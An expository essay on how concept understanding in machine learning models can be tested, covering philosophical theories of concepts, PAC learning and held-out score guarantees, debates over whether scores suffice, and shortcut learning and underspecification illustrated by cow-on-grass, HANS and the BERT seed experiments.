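# Testing a machine learning model's grasp of a concept by scoring its outputs

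## What is it to have a concept, and what could a test of it look at?

A concept is a general category or rule that applies to some cases and not to others. "Haiku", "bachelor", "square" and "inside" are all concepts. A single fact, such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, is not a concept because it supplies no rule that anyone could apply to a new case, as Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Philosophers since Socrates have asked what it takes to have a concept. People who build and buy AI systems now face a practical version of that question, because a program can give many right answers about haiku without making clear what, if anything, it has grasped about them.

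The haiku is a convenient example because the concept is simple and most people half know it. In the traditional Japanese form, the poem has phrases of five, seven and five sound units, a word that points to a season, and a "cutting word" that marks a break. English-speaking schoolchildren usually learn only the count, as syllables. Someone who has the concept can show it in several ways. She may sort poems into haiku and the rest, write a haiku on a subject that a friend picks, supply a fitting last line for a haiku that lacks one, or state the definition. She may also justify a judgment, for example that a poem is not a haiku because its middle line has eight syllables.

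Mancoridis and colleagues gave language models versions of the first four tasks. Their example of a repair is a half-hidden haiku that the model has to complete. Nobody could check every possible demonstration of understanding, so in everyday life people settle for a few. A clear definition of the haiku normally convinces a listener that the speaker understands haiku.

### Extension and meaning

The extension of a concept is the set of cases it applies to, so the extension of "haiku" is the set of all haiku. The meaning of "haiku" is what a poem has to be like to count as one. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the standard example of the difference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning, but perhaps apply to exactly the same animals. If so, someone who thought only about kidneys could correctly sort every animal into those with hearts and those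 without.

Adding imaginary animals can separate the concept of having a heart from the concept of having kidneys, but imaginary cases can't separate every pair of concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* gives the example of triangular and trilateral figures. Any figure with three angles must have three sides, so no possible figure falls under only one of the two concepts, yet one is about angles and the other is about sides.

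If an anthology prints every haiku on three lines and every other poem on four or more, then "haiku" and "three-line poem" describe the same poems in that book. A reader could separate the haiku from the other poems without a mistake by counting syllables and looking for references to seasons, or just by counting lines, and the result would be the same. Only a poem from outside the book, such as a haiku printed on a single line, would show which method the reader used.

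Traditional logic paired the two notions, which Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, calls "extent" and "intent". The extent of "human" includes Socrates and Caesar, and its intent includes properties such as being rational and walking on two legs. Adding properties to the intent can only shrink the extent or leave it the same. Someone who knows the whole intent can in principle work out who belongs to the extent. Inferring the intent from a few members is much less reliable, because they will fit many different lists of properties.

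That asymmetry matters for machines because, as Räz (2023) observes in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, developers train such systems on partial extensions, or labelled examples, whereas the people who labelled the examples relied on what they already knew of the meaning. The mathematical theory of learning simply defines a concept by its extension, but Räz holds that extension and meaning both matter. On his undemanding account, a system has part of the meaning of "cat" if it represents some of the relations between that concept and others, such as that a cat is an animal, has a head and four legs, and usually has fur.

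### Accounts of having a concept

People disagree about what it is to have a concept, partly because they use the word for different things. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use "concept" for representations in the mind or brain and logicians for sets of real and possible objects, while philosophers of mind have proposed several things, including rules of inference and abilities to tell things apart. Four accounts matter most for testing.

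The oldest view is that having a concept means knowing its definition. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks what piety is and rejects a list of pious acts because he wants to know what they all share. In the modern form of this view, a definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, a bachelor must be unmarried and a man, and anyone who meets both conditions is a bachelor. One tests a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples. As a definition of a haiku, "a poem of three lines" is too broad and "a poem of seventeen syllables about a frog" is too narrow.

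According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), this account is attractive because the same few components explain how people learn a concept, how they sort cases under it and what it applies to. But hardly any proposed definitions have held up. Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, and philosophers still have no agreed replacement. The schoolroom definition of haiku also seems to fail. Bashō, one of the form's classical masters, sometimes departed from the seventeen units and sometimes left out the cutting word, and at least one long-running American haiku journal mostly prints poems that avoid five-seven-five. To keep the definition, we would have to say that these poems, including Bashō's, are not haiku.

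A looser account, the prototype theory, replaces the definition with typical examples. On this account, a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties, and more typical things have more of them. The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the things a word applies to often share only a family resemblance, and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch gave it experimental support in the 1970s. People rate apples as more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. If everyone sorted by definition, there would be no obvious reason for the difference, since both fruits meet the conditions equally well.

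Otsuka sets out the arithmetic behind this. Treat each relevant property as a dimension, and write x<sub>i</sub>(a) for the value of item a on dimension i. One simple measure of the distance between items a and b is then

Σ w<sub>i</sub> · |x<sub>i</sub>(a) − x<sub>i</sub>(b)|

where the weight w<sub>i</sub> expresses how much property i matters. Suppose the dimensions are syllables, lines and the presence of a season (1 or 0), all with weight 1, and the prototype has the values 17, 3 and 1. A seasonal three-line poem of fifteen syllables lies at distance 2. A limerick with thirty-five syllables, five lines and no season lies at 18 + 2 + 1 = 21. The concept becomes a cloud of nearby points with no sharp edge, and Bashō's irregular poems can stay inside it.

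Similarity to a prototype explains people's quick judgments well, but their considered judgments less well. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Some psychologists conclude that people also hold small theories about the things they classify, such as that hidden properties matter more than looks in making something a dog. The prototype theory also has difficulty with combined concepts. For example, a typical pet fish is brightly coloured, but this can't be derived from the typical pet or the typical fish.

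A third group of philosophers holds that having a concept is having an ability. Having the concept "cat" might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, develops a view of this kind from Wittgenstein, on which someone has understood if they can do something in the right way, whether in words or by silently sorting objects into piles. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and people usually judge it relative to a comparison class. For example, a child can understand haiku well for a four-year-old. People also draw on many kinds of evidence at once when they make such judgments. Critics object that the view doesn't explain the ability itself. They think something must go on inside the person who sorts correctly, and that an account of concepts ought to describe it.

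On the remaining account, having a concept means being able to reason with it. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom borrows Wilfrid Sellars's comparison of a human observer with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is present, and with a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees. The parrot and the thermostat respond reliably to the right things, but Brandom argues that neither has a concept, because neither can infer anything from its response. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". On this account, grasping a concept requires practical mastery of what follows from applying it and what it follows from, so nobody can have just one concept. A person who calls a poem a haiku must be ready to accept that it is short and not a sonnet, and to withdraw or defend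 the verdict if someone points out a fourth line.

Brandom's mastery is itself a kind of know-how, so his view overlaps with the ability view, but the two differ over sorting. On the ability view, a reliable sorter has at least part of what having a concept requires. For Brandom, sorting alone is not enough, however reliable it is, because the parrot can do it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question of how concepts are structured as unsettled; some philosophers hold that one concept has several structures for different jobs, and a few would drop the notion of a concept altogether. Testers have to choose a test before the question is settled, and their choice already leans towards one of the answers. Asking for a definition of the haiku makes most sense if concepts are definitions. A tester who favours prototypes will want to include odd haiku as well as typical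 ones, and a follower of Brandom will want to hear the sorter defend a verdict.

### Two senses of articulation

Sorting poems applies a concept, but how the sorter holds that concept is a separate question. The word "articulation" covers two different answers. Verbal articulation is stating the concept's content, as a dictionary entry does, or as a teacher does when she explains why a pupil's poem fails. Internal articulation is the structure inside a person or machine that carries the concept. It might include one part that detects the season, another that keeps the count, and a way of combining the two to reach a verdict.

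The ability to apply a concept and the ability to explain it can each be present without much sign of the other. A poet may write faultless haiku for years but explain very badly what makes them haiku. This is the familiar gap between knowing how to do something and knowing the reasons. A student may recite the definition and then write a middle line of eight syllables instead of seven.

Räz reports an example of internal articulation from image recognition. Researchers examined a scene-classification system and found that, in learning to recognise airfields and hangars, it had apparently developed a detector for aeroplanes. "Aeroplane" was not among the classes it had to predict, so it could not output that label. Räz cautions that the same patch of a photograph fits many descriptions, and that where a person sees a plane, the system may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

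### The machines and the vocabulary of testing

The system in that example is a neural network, a program made up of many simple numerical units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. A picture or a text enters as numbers, and the last layer produces the output. The activity of the layers in between is a long list of numbers, called a vector. Otsuka notes that a good network gives similar things vectors that lie close together, much as the prototype theory describes.

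Training sets the network's weights. For a haiku sorter, a developer would supply poems labeled "haiku" or "not haiku". The training program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes a rule about seasons or syllables into the network.

A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It can produce whole answers by predicting one piece after another, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Unlike a haiku sorter, which can only sort, a language model can attempt all five haiku tasks, including the definition and the justification. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training, often through rewards for correct final answers, that leads it to write out intermediate steps before it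 answers. Those steps can read like a justification, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Developers measure how well training has worked by testing the network on cases it wasn't trained on. If they have 10,000 labelled poems, they might train on 8,000 and keep the other 2,000 as a held-out test set. A network that gets 1,900 of those right scores 95%. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, one can then expect it to score about 95% on a new sample from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same probability of each kind of poem. If the source was the anthology with the three-line haiku, this expectation applies only to poems printed in that style. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many benchmarks for language models take questions from school, university-entrance and medical exams.

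Construct validity, a term from the study of people, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A sorting test on the anthology has poor construct validity as a test of the haiku concept, because a reader who only counts lines gets full marks.

Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is how that ability shows on a particular test. A poet with a fever may miscount syllables without having lost the concept of a haiku. Language models take in text as chunks that need not line up with syllables, so a model's wrong count may reflect difficulty with counting more than a misunderstanding of haiku. Performance can also overstate competence, because blind guessing on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time when the answers are evenly split.

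### Outputs, statements and internals

To find out whether a model has the concept of a haiku, a tester can examine its outputs on particular cases, such as its verdicts on whether poems are haiku, the haiku it writes, and the missing lines it supplies. Outputs are the easiest evidence to collect, and verdicts are also easy to score. The ability view also gives outputs priority. Stokhof argues that once understanding is a matter of what a system can do, the criteria for it shift from the "inner" to the "outer", and the lack of anything recognisable as a human mental state is no longer enough to show that a machine doesn't understand.

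The tester can also examine statements about the concept, such as a definition or the reason for a verdict. For a language model, these are outputs too. They describe what a haiku is, so the tester can compare them with the model's verdicts on particular poems. A model that defines a haiku as having lines of five, seven and five syllables, then accepts a poem with lines of five, eight and five, has given inconsistent answers.

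Lastly, a test could look at the network's internals, meaning its weights and the activity in its hidden layers. A researcher with access to a network can record every number in it, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Interpreting those numbers is harder. The methods that Räz reviews rely on people to specify or recognise a concept from sets of examples, and examples can fit more than one concept, inside the network as well as outside it. If a unit becomes active for every haiku in the anthology and for no other poem, it may be detecting haiku or just poems with three lines.

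## Why does machine learning score outputs and not ask how the concept is held?

A developer who wants to know whether a network has learned to recognise haiku usually just counts its right answers on held-out poems. She doesn't ask it what a haiku is, and she rarely looks at its weights. This practice is much older than today's language models. Developers follow it partly because a theory of learning defines learning by right answers, and partly because it is practical for building and comparing systems.

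### A concept as a function

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to define precisely what it means for a machine to acquire a skill without explicit programming. He considered only skills of recognition, such as telling whether something is a table. By his definition, a machine has learned a concept once it has worked out a program for recognising it, even if it can't describe the concept or justify its verdicts.

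Each case in Valiant's model is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a poem, the questions might be whether it has three lines, has seventeen syllables and refers to a season. A concept is a function that takes such a list and returns 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't. Three questions give eight possible lists, and a simple version of the haiku concept returns 1 for (1, 1, 1) and 0 for the other seven. Valiant also allows for unanswered questions, in which case the function returns 1 only if it would return 1 for every possible way of answering them.

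Suppose one program checks the three conditions in turn, while another looks up the poem's list in a stored table with eight rows. Only the first resembles a person who knows the definition. In Valiant's model both have learned the same concept, because they return the same answer for every list and the model defines a concept only by those answers. "Triangular" and "trilateral" would also count as one concept, since they apply to the same figures.

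Valiant doesn't require perfection. Cases come from a distribution D, which he takes to be fixed arbitrarily by nature, and a mistake matters only as much as the case is likely to come up. In the notation of later textbooks, if f is the true concept and g is the program that the machine has arrived at, the error of g is

err<sub>D</sub>(g) = P<sub>x∼D</sub>[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

or the probability that g and f disagree about a case x drawn from D. If they disagree about 3% of the poems that D supplies, the error is 0.03. If they disagree only about poems that D never supplies, the error is zero.

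A learner may also be unlucky and see an unrepresentative batch of examples. The theory therefore asks for a low error most of the time. For every concept f in some class and every distribution D, a successful learner must satisfy

P[err<sub>D</sub>(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability concerns the random draw of training examples. The program has to be approximately correct, to within ε, and the learner has to find such a program with probability at least 1 − δ. Computer scientists now call this "probably approximately correct" learning.

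Valiant's original condition differs slightly. He used a single number h and set both ε and δ to 1/h, though he remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise. His learner could wrongly reject some cases but never wrongly accept one. It also had to run in feasible time, which meant time that grew no faster than a polynomial in h, in the number of questions and in the size of the program to be learned.

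A simple learner can meet the condition by elimination. Suppose a developer lists twenty possible requirements for a haiku, such as having three lines, having seventeen syllables, referring to a season and mentioning an animal. Only some of them belong to the true concept. The learner starts by requiring all twenty, then reads genuine haiku and drops any requirement that one of them fails. For example, it drops the animal requirement when it first reads a haiku without an animal. Its rule never accepts a poem that isn't a haiku, because it never drops a true requirement.

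This process can't keep making many mistakes for long, because while the rule still rejects more than one haiku in twenty, each new haiku has more than a one-in-twenty chance of striking out a condition, and there are only twenty conditions to strike. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) examples are enough for such a process, where S is the number of possible strikes. With S and h both equal to 20, the formula gives 40 × (20 + 3.0), or about 920 haiku. After reading them, the learner has at least a 95% chance of having a rule that rejects no more than 5% of haiku from the same source, whatever the source is.

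But if the source is an anthology that prints every haiku on three lines, the learner will never strike out "three lines". The finished rule will reject a haiku printed on a single line, even if the true concept has nothing to do with layout. The rule's error is still zero because the anthology contains no such haiku, and the learner has fully met Valiant's condition.

Valiant did restrict the form of the program. His learner has to return a program of the same type as the target, and he proves his results for three types of logical expression. These limits concern what a machine can learn in a feasible time. If good ciphers exist, for example, some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples. Otherwise, an eavesdropper could learn to encrypt messages by watching. Valiant also suggests that a teacher may have to build up complicated concepts from simpler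 ones, naming each along the way. But whether the final program counts as correct depends only on its answers.

### What a held-out score guarantees

Valiant's condition concerns a procedure for learning. Once a network exists, its developer can ignore how it learned and estimate its error directly. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 justifies this approach.

Let p be the network's true accuracy, which is one minus its error under D. Let p̂ be the share of n test cases that it gets right. If the cases are independent draws from D, then for any margin t

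P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nt²</sup>

The left side is the probability that the score misses the true accuracy by t or more. To be 95% confident, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(ln 40 / 2n)

The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69. With 1,000 test cases, t is √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A network that gets 950 of the 1,000 right therefore has a true accuracy between 90.7% and 99.3%, with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that at least 95 in 100 such test sets would give an interval that contains the true accuracy.

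The margin shrinks slowly as n grows, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of n. It is 13.6 points with 100 cases and 1.4 with 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible accuracy. For a network that scores about 95% on 1,000 cases, the usual textbook approximation gives a margin of 1.4 points instead of 4.3.

The formula uses the number of cases and the margin, but nothing about the network. A developer can therefore apply it to a network with a billion weights, a lookup table or a student without knowing which produced the answers. Much of scoring's appeal is that it gives a guarantee even about systems that nobody understands.

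However, the guarantee covers only further cases from D. Testing on ten million more poems from the anthology, whose haiku have three lines, would narrow the interval to almost nothing, but the network's accuracy on one-line haiku could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Why the habit suited the field

The main alternative to learning from examples was to write the concept down. Engineers questioned specialists and turned their answers into rules for programs called expert systems. Valiant mentions the two most famous, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, and MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections. An expert system holds its concepts as explicit rules, so a doctor who disagrees with its advice can find the rule responsible.

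Programming a concept by hand requires someone who can state the rule, but definitions of everyday concepts usually have exceptions, as programmers repeatedly found when they tried to write them. To recognise tables in photographs, a programmer would also have to define a table in terms of the brightness of pixels. Valiant observes that people often learn a skill and then "find it difficult to articulate what algorithm" they are using, and he thought it would be especially significant if machines could learn such skills.

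That choice of target also shaped the test. If no one can state what a table is, there is no agreed definition to compare the machine's with. People can still label a photograph "table", and their labels are then the only standard available. People turned to machine learning largely because they couldn't articulate the concept themselves, so they had little basis for requiring the machine to do it.

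Scoring outputs also takes little effort once the labels exist, and the same measure can guide training. Statements take more effort to judge. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define thirty-two concepts, they graded all 224 definitions themselves, because some needed specialised knowledge. Labels can require expert work too, and for part of the same project they hired behavioural scientists to supply them. But labels can be reused to score later models, whereas somebody has to read each new definition.

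Scores on a shared test set also let rival groups compare their systems without agreeing on much else. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, describes such tests going back to at least the 1960s. They test coreference, where different expressions refer to the same thing, as "he" and "Bashō" do in "Bashō stopped because he heard a frog". Porada points out that meaning is abstract and nobody can observe it, but people can study the inferences that a sentence supports. Two researchers with incompatible theories of meaning will normally agree that "he" is Bashō, so they can also agree on how many pronouns a program got right.

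Researchers agree less about coreference than they seem to. Porada found that widely used datasets define it differently, and that the same systems can rank differently on different benchmarks. One difficulty is general statements such as "A haiku is short, so it suits a postcard", where it isn't obvious that "a haiku" and "it" refer to any particular thing. Dataset builders have to decide how to treat such sentences, and their decision becomes part of what the score measures.

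Sharing a test set also weakens the statistical guarantee. Suppose a hundred groups each test one finished network on the same 1,000 cases, and we want the margin to hold for all of them at once. We then have to divide the 5% chance of error among the hundred networks, which changes ln 40 to ln 4,000 and increases the margin from 4.3 points to 6.4. That increase is tolerable, but the problem is worse if the groups look at their scores, adjust their networks and try again, because the networks then depend on the test cases and the simple calculation no longer applies.

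Finally, networks are hard to read. Valiant's learners return logical expressions, so a person could take a minute to read the finished haiku rule, see how the program held the concept, and object to the words "three lines." A modern network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of unlabeled weights. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft Research, expects explanation to become even harder, and perhaps intractable, as models grow. Most developers have had to choose between scoring the outputs and having no measure at all.

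### From X-rays to exams

For a long time, people drew only modest conclusions from these scores. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies X-rays. If it scores well, its users expect it to do well on more X-rays from a similar source, but nobody credits it with understanding vision. Its users also know that it may not do well if the source changes, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner.

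People treat language models' scores differently. When a model passes a medical or legal exam, they conclude that it understands some medicine or law. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a change in how people interpret evaluations, since scores are still calculated the same way.

Hoeffding's inequality supports only the more modest interpretation, because it covers other questions from the same examiners but not patients in a clinic. Extending the exam result to the clinic requires a further assumption about what else a system that passes the exam can do. That assumption is often reasonable for human candidates, but for language models it depends on whether their misunderstandings resemble human ones, which needs separate evidence.

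The change came partly because people use language models for many different tasks. The developer of an X-ray classifier can sample the kind of image it will be given. But people bring letters, code, poems and symptoms to the same language model, and nobody can specify the distribution of everything they will ask. The word "understands" is convenient because it covers cases that no one has thought to list. For example, a buyer who hears that a model understands contracts will expect it to handle an unusual one.

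I doubt that the change was as sharp as Mancoridis and colleagues suggest.

Porada's history of coreference tests shows that language researchers treated the scores as evidence of understanding decades before today's models. More recently, researchers have given models exams written for people and relied on the confidence that people already place in those exams.

### The case for looking no further

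One response is to drop the word "understands" and keep the scores. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) call people "indifferentists" if they think it doesn't much matter how a model produces its outputs, as long as they are the outputs we want. They say people practise this view more often than they defend it in print. As examples, they cite Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) and a podcast interview with Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies attacks on AI systems.

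In the interview *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (Carlini and Scarfe, 2025), Carlini doubts that talking about what a model is doing internally helps, and recommends that people "just look at the input output behavior". He is equally wary of arguments about whether models reason. He says sceptics choose a definition of reasoning that excludes language models, while enthusiasts define it as whatever the models do, so each side assumes its own answer. A model's score doesn't depend on which definition is right. Alan Turing had a similar motive in 1950 when he proposed judging machines by their typed replies.

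In his own example, Carlini is less indifferent to how a model holds a concept than he is in his advice. In 2023 he found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI language model, could play chess fairly well by predicting the next move in a written list of moves. Its moves were almost always legal, although the rules for legal moves are complicated, nobody had told it the rules, and it had no board to look at. From these outputs alone, Carlini concludes that it must in some sense have something inside it that accurately models the position.

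Besides counting legal moves, Carlini took an ordinary position, made up a sequence of absurd moves that led to it, and asked the model to continue. The model still played mostly legal moves, but they were bizarre. According to Carlini, training had taught it to continue games in the style of the moves so far, not to win. Scoring the model only on normal games would not have revealed this. This example suggests that outputs can reveal a good deal if the tester chooses them with some idea of what might be happening inside the model.

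A stronger argument for indifference comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because it worked. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses a position of this kind, reliabilism, as a rival to the more common demand that medical AI be explainable. On this view, a doctor may rely on a program that tests have shown to be reliable, even if she can't say why it works. Sarkar similarly argues that a model can be useful even when both the model and the explanation of it are incorrect.

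Grote doesn't treat opacity as bad in itself either. He considers it a problem insofar as it hinders two aims, ensuring that a program will still work on new cases and helping doctors and machines make good decisions together. But both aims come up constantly in hospitals. A doctor can use the trials that justify aspirin to predict how it will work on the next thousand ordinary headaches, but they are less help with a patient unlike anyone in the trials.

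### The doctor and the unusual case

Queloz and Beckmann reply with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. They argue that to decide how far to trust it, she needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is only repeating medical language. If she tries to avoid that question, they argue, she will end up asking it in other words. They call this the reintroduction argument.

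Queloz and Beckmann direct part of their argument at "deflationists", who say that a language model only performs calculations or matches patterns. They accept that these descriptions are correct, but object that they fit an excellent diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well, so they can't help a doctor choose between the two. If she decides to trust the model only when its patterns follow the causes of the disease, and not just words that often occur together, she is drawing the distinction between understanding and parroting in different terms.

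The indifferentist can instead offer her the model's track record, say a score of 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model could get that score by relying heavily on shortcuts, cues that happen to give right answers on the benchmark. The score also averages over cases that may be nothing like hers. If the benchmark has 1,000 cases and twenty are as strange as hers, the model could get all twenty wrong, answer 950 of the other 980 correctly, and still score 95%.

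If we score the model only on the strange cases, and there are twenty of them, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 30 points in either direction. Queloz and Beckmann raise a deeper difficulty that more data wouldn't remove. To pick out the relevant cases, the doctor has to know which earlier patients resemble this one in the ways that matter. That depends on what is causing the illness, which she didn't know when she consulted the model and was her reason for consulting it.

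Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has to consider the process inside the model that produces its answers, which stays the same from one case to the next. She might ask whether the diagnosis depends on the factors that actually make a difference to the disease, whether the model would still succeed if the case varied, whether its diagnosis fits with what it says about complications and treatment, or whether it has reduced its examples to an underlying rule. Each of these questions corresponds to an existing philosophical account of understanding, and they think any other question good enough to help her will too.

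The argument works better against relying on a score than against relying on outputs. The doctor can check whether the diagnosis changes when she alters a symptom that should matter, or when she rewords the case in a way that shouldn't. She can also ask what else would be true if the diagnosis were right and order a test for it. All of this is evidence from outputs, and Queloz and Beckmann recommend trying novel cases and changes of framing. An indifferentist could accept all these checks and still decline to examine the model's internals.

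She could also look at how confident the model is. A model is well calibrated if about 30% of the answers it gives a probability of 30% are correct. Its confidence would then give her a figure for this diagnosis instead of one for the whole benchmark. In the interview, Carlini cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model was well calibrated after its initial training but much less so after further training to make it easier to use. But even good calibration is an average. The answers given with 90% confidence may include many routine cases and a few strange ones, and the strange ones may be wrong far more than 10% of the time.

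A critic might also say that the doctor needs only reliability on cases like hers, and that calling this "understanding" adds nothing. Queloz and Beckmann would not be very troubled, because they claim only that the concept returns "in all but name". The dispute is therefore partly about words. But even without the word "understanding", an average over one group of cases doesn't settle how far to trust an answer about a case that may not belong to that group.

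How much this matters depends on the decision. Queloz and Beckmann also mention a professor who has to decide whether to send students to an AI tutor. If the students' questions are like the test questions, and an occasional wrong answer does little harm, the professor learns most of what he needs to know from a 95% score. The same goes for a company that filters a steady stream of junk email. Both are deciding about a large batch of cases, which is what the theory of held-out scores covers. The doctor, however, is deciding about one patient, and she consulted the model because the case was unusual.

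The doctor can't inspect a network between appointments, and few specialists could do it for her. Queloz and Beckmann concede that tracing how a model reached a single diagnosis justifies trusting it only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. She will probably question the model further and order the test.

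## How can two models with the same score differ?

If a doctor could choose between two diagnostic models that both scored 95%, the scores would give her no reason to prefer either. The models might have misdiagnosed different test patients, which she could find out by comparing their answers. But they might also have agreed on every test patient and still disagree about her own patient.

Two models with the same score can differ because a set of examples usually doesn't determine which rule a network will learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out cases. They compare this to having more unknowns than equations. Someone who knows only that x + y = 10 can't tell whether x is 3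 or 7, and any method that returns a single answer must use something besides the equation to choose it.

### A cow on a beach

Suppose a developer wants a network to recognise cows. We can describe each picture by whether it shows a cow, whether it shows an animal, and whether it shows grass. Since every cow is an animal, six combinations are possible. Her collection contains only four, because she photographed cows only in pastures and other animals only elsewhere.

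| Picture | In the collection? | Verdict of "cow" | Verdict of "animal on grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cat on a sofa | Yes | No | No |
| Empty meadow | Yes | No | No |
| Parked car | Yes | No | No |
| Cow on a beach | No | Yes | No |
| Sheep in a pasture | No | No | Yes |

However she divides the collection into training and test pictures, both rules get every picture right. So do two other rules: "cow on grass", which rejects both of the missing kinds, and "cow, or any animal on grass", which accepts both. If k kinds of picture are missing, 2<sup>k</sup> different rules fit the collection perfectly. With twenty missing kinds, there are more than a million. The guarantee that comes with a held-out score applies equally to all of them.

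Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that software which recognised cows in alpine pastures missed or mislabelled cows on a beach, in the waves and on a boat. To study the problem systematically, they collected pictures from twenty camera traps, which are automatic wildlife cameras. Systems trained on pictures from a few of the locations did poorly on pictures from the others, especially when they had to name the animal.

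### Why training favours the grass

A rule like "animal on grass" is a shortcut, since it works on the test pictures but fails elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer matched shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, while a person would normally have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

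The network could classify the training pictures equally well by shape or by position. According to Geirhos and colleagues, what a network learns in such a case also depends on its design, on how the training program penalises errors and on how the program adjusts the weights. Their network had separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have relied on position in this way. The usual methods of adjusting weights also tend to find simple functions.

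The penalty matters because it almost disappears once a shortcut works. The most common one for classification is

−ln p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a two-way guess, p is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If detecting grass raises p to 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.01. Learning what a cow looks like could then save at most another 0.01 per picture, so the training program has hardly any reason to change the weights.

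Collecting more pictures often doesn't help, because most cows do stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. More scans from the same hospitals would have contained the same tokens.

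### A test for shortcuts in language

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second (the second must be true if the first is), contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers commonly trained models on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, and tested them on further pairs from the same source.

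McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. This rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but it gives the same answer, wrongly, when the first is "The judge paid the actor". Among MNLI's training pairs, the rule is right in 2,158 of the cases where it applies and wrong in 261, an accuracy of 89%. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, and a model could handle those with another crude rule about the word "not".

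The HANS test checks whether a model relies on word overlap. It has thirty sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, and word overlap gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The four models tested included BERT, a Google language model trained further on MNLI, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". When it wasn't, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%.

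An average over all of HANS would have been only a little above 50%, which would have looked like guessing. The separate scores show that the models were following a rule other than the intended one. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the MNLI training data, which did not make clear how that distinction affects inference.

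### One hundred copies of one model

The HANS results came from one trained copy of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained one hundred copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same language model and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of one small added layer. A random number generator chose both, starting from a number called a seed.

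| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS: swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% |
| HANS: overlap misleads, with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% |
| HANS: overlap misleads, with a passive | 0% | 4% |

On MNLI, any two of the hundred copies agreed on 93% of the examples on average, and all hundred were right about 6,526 of the 9,815. But a developer who trained only one copy could have got a model that never recognised a swap or one that recognised two-thirds of them, and she could not have told which from its MNLI score.

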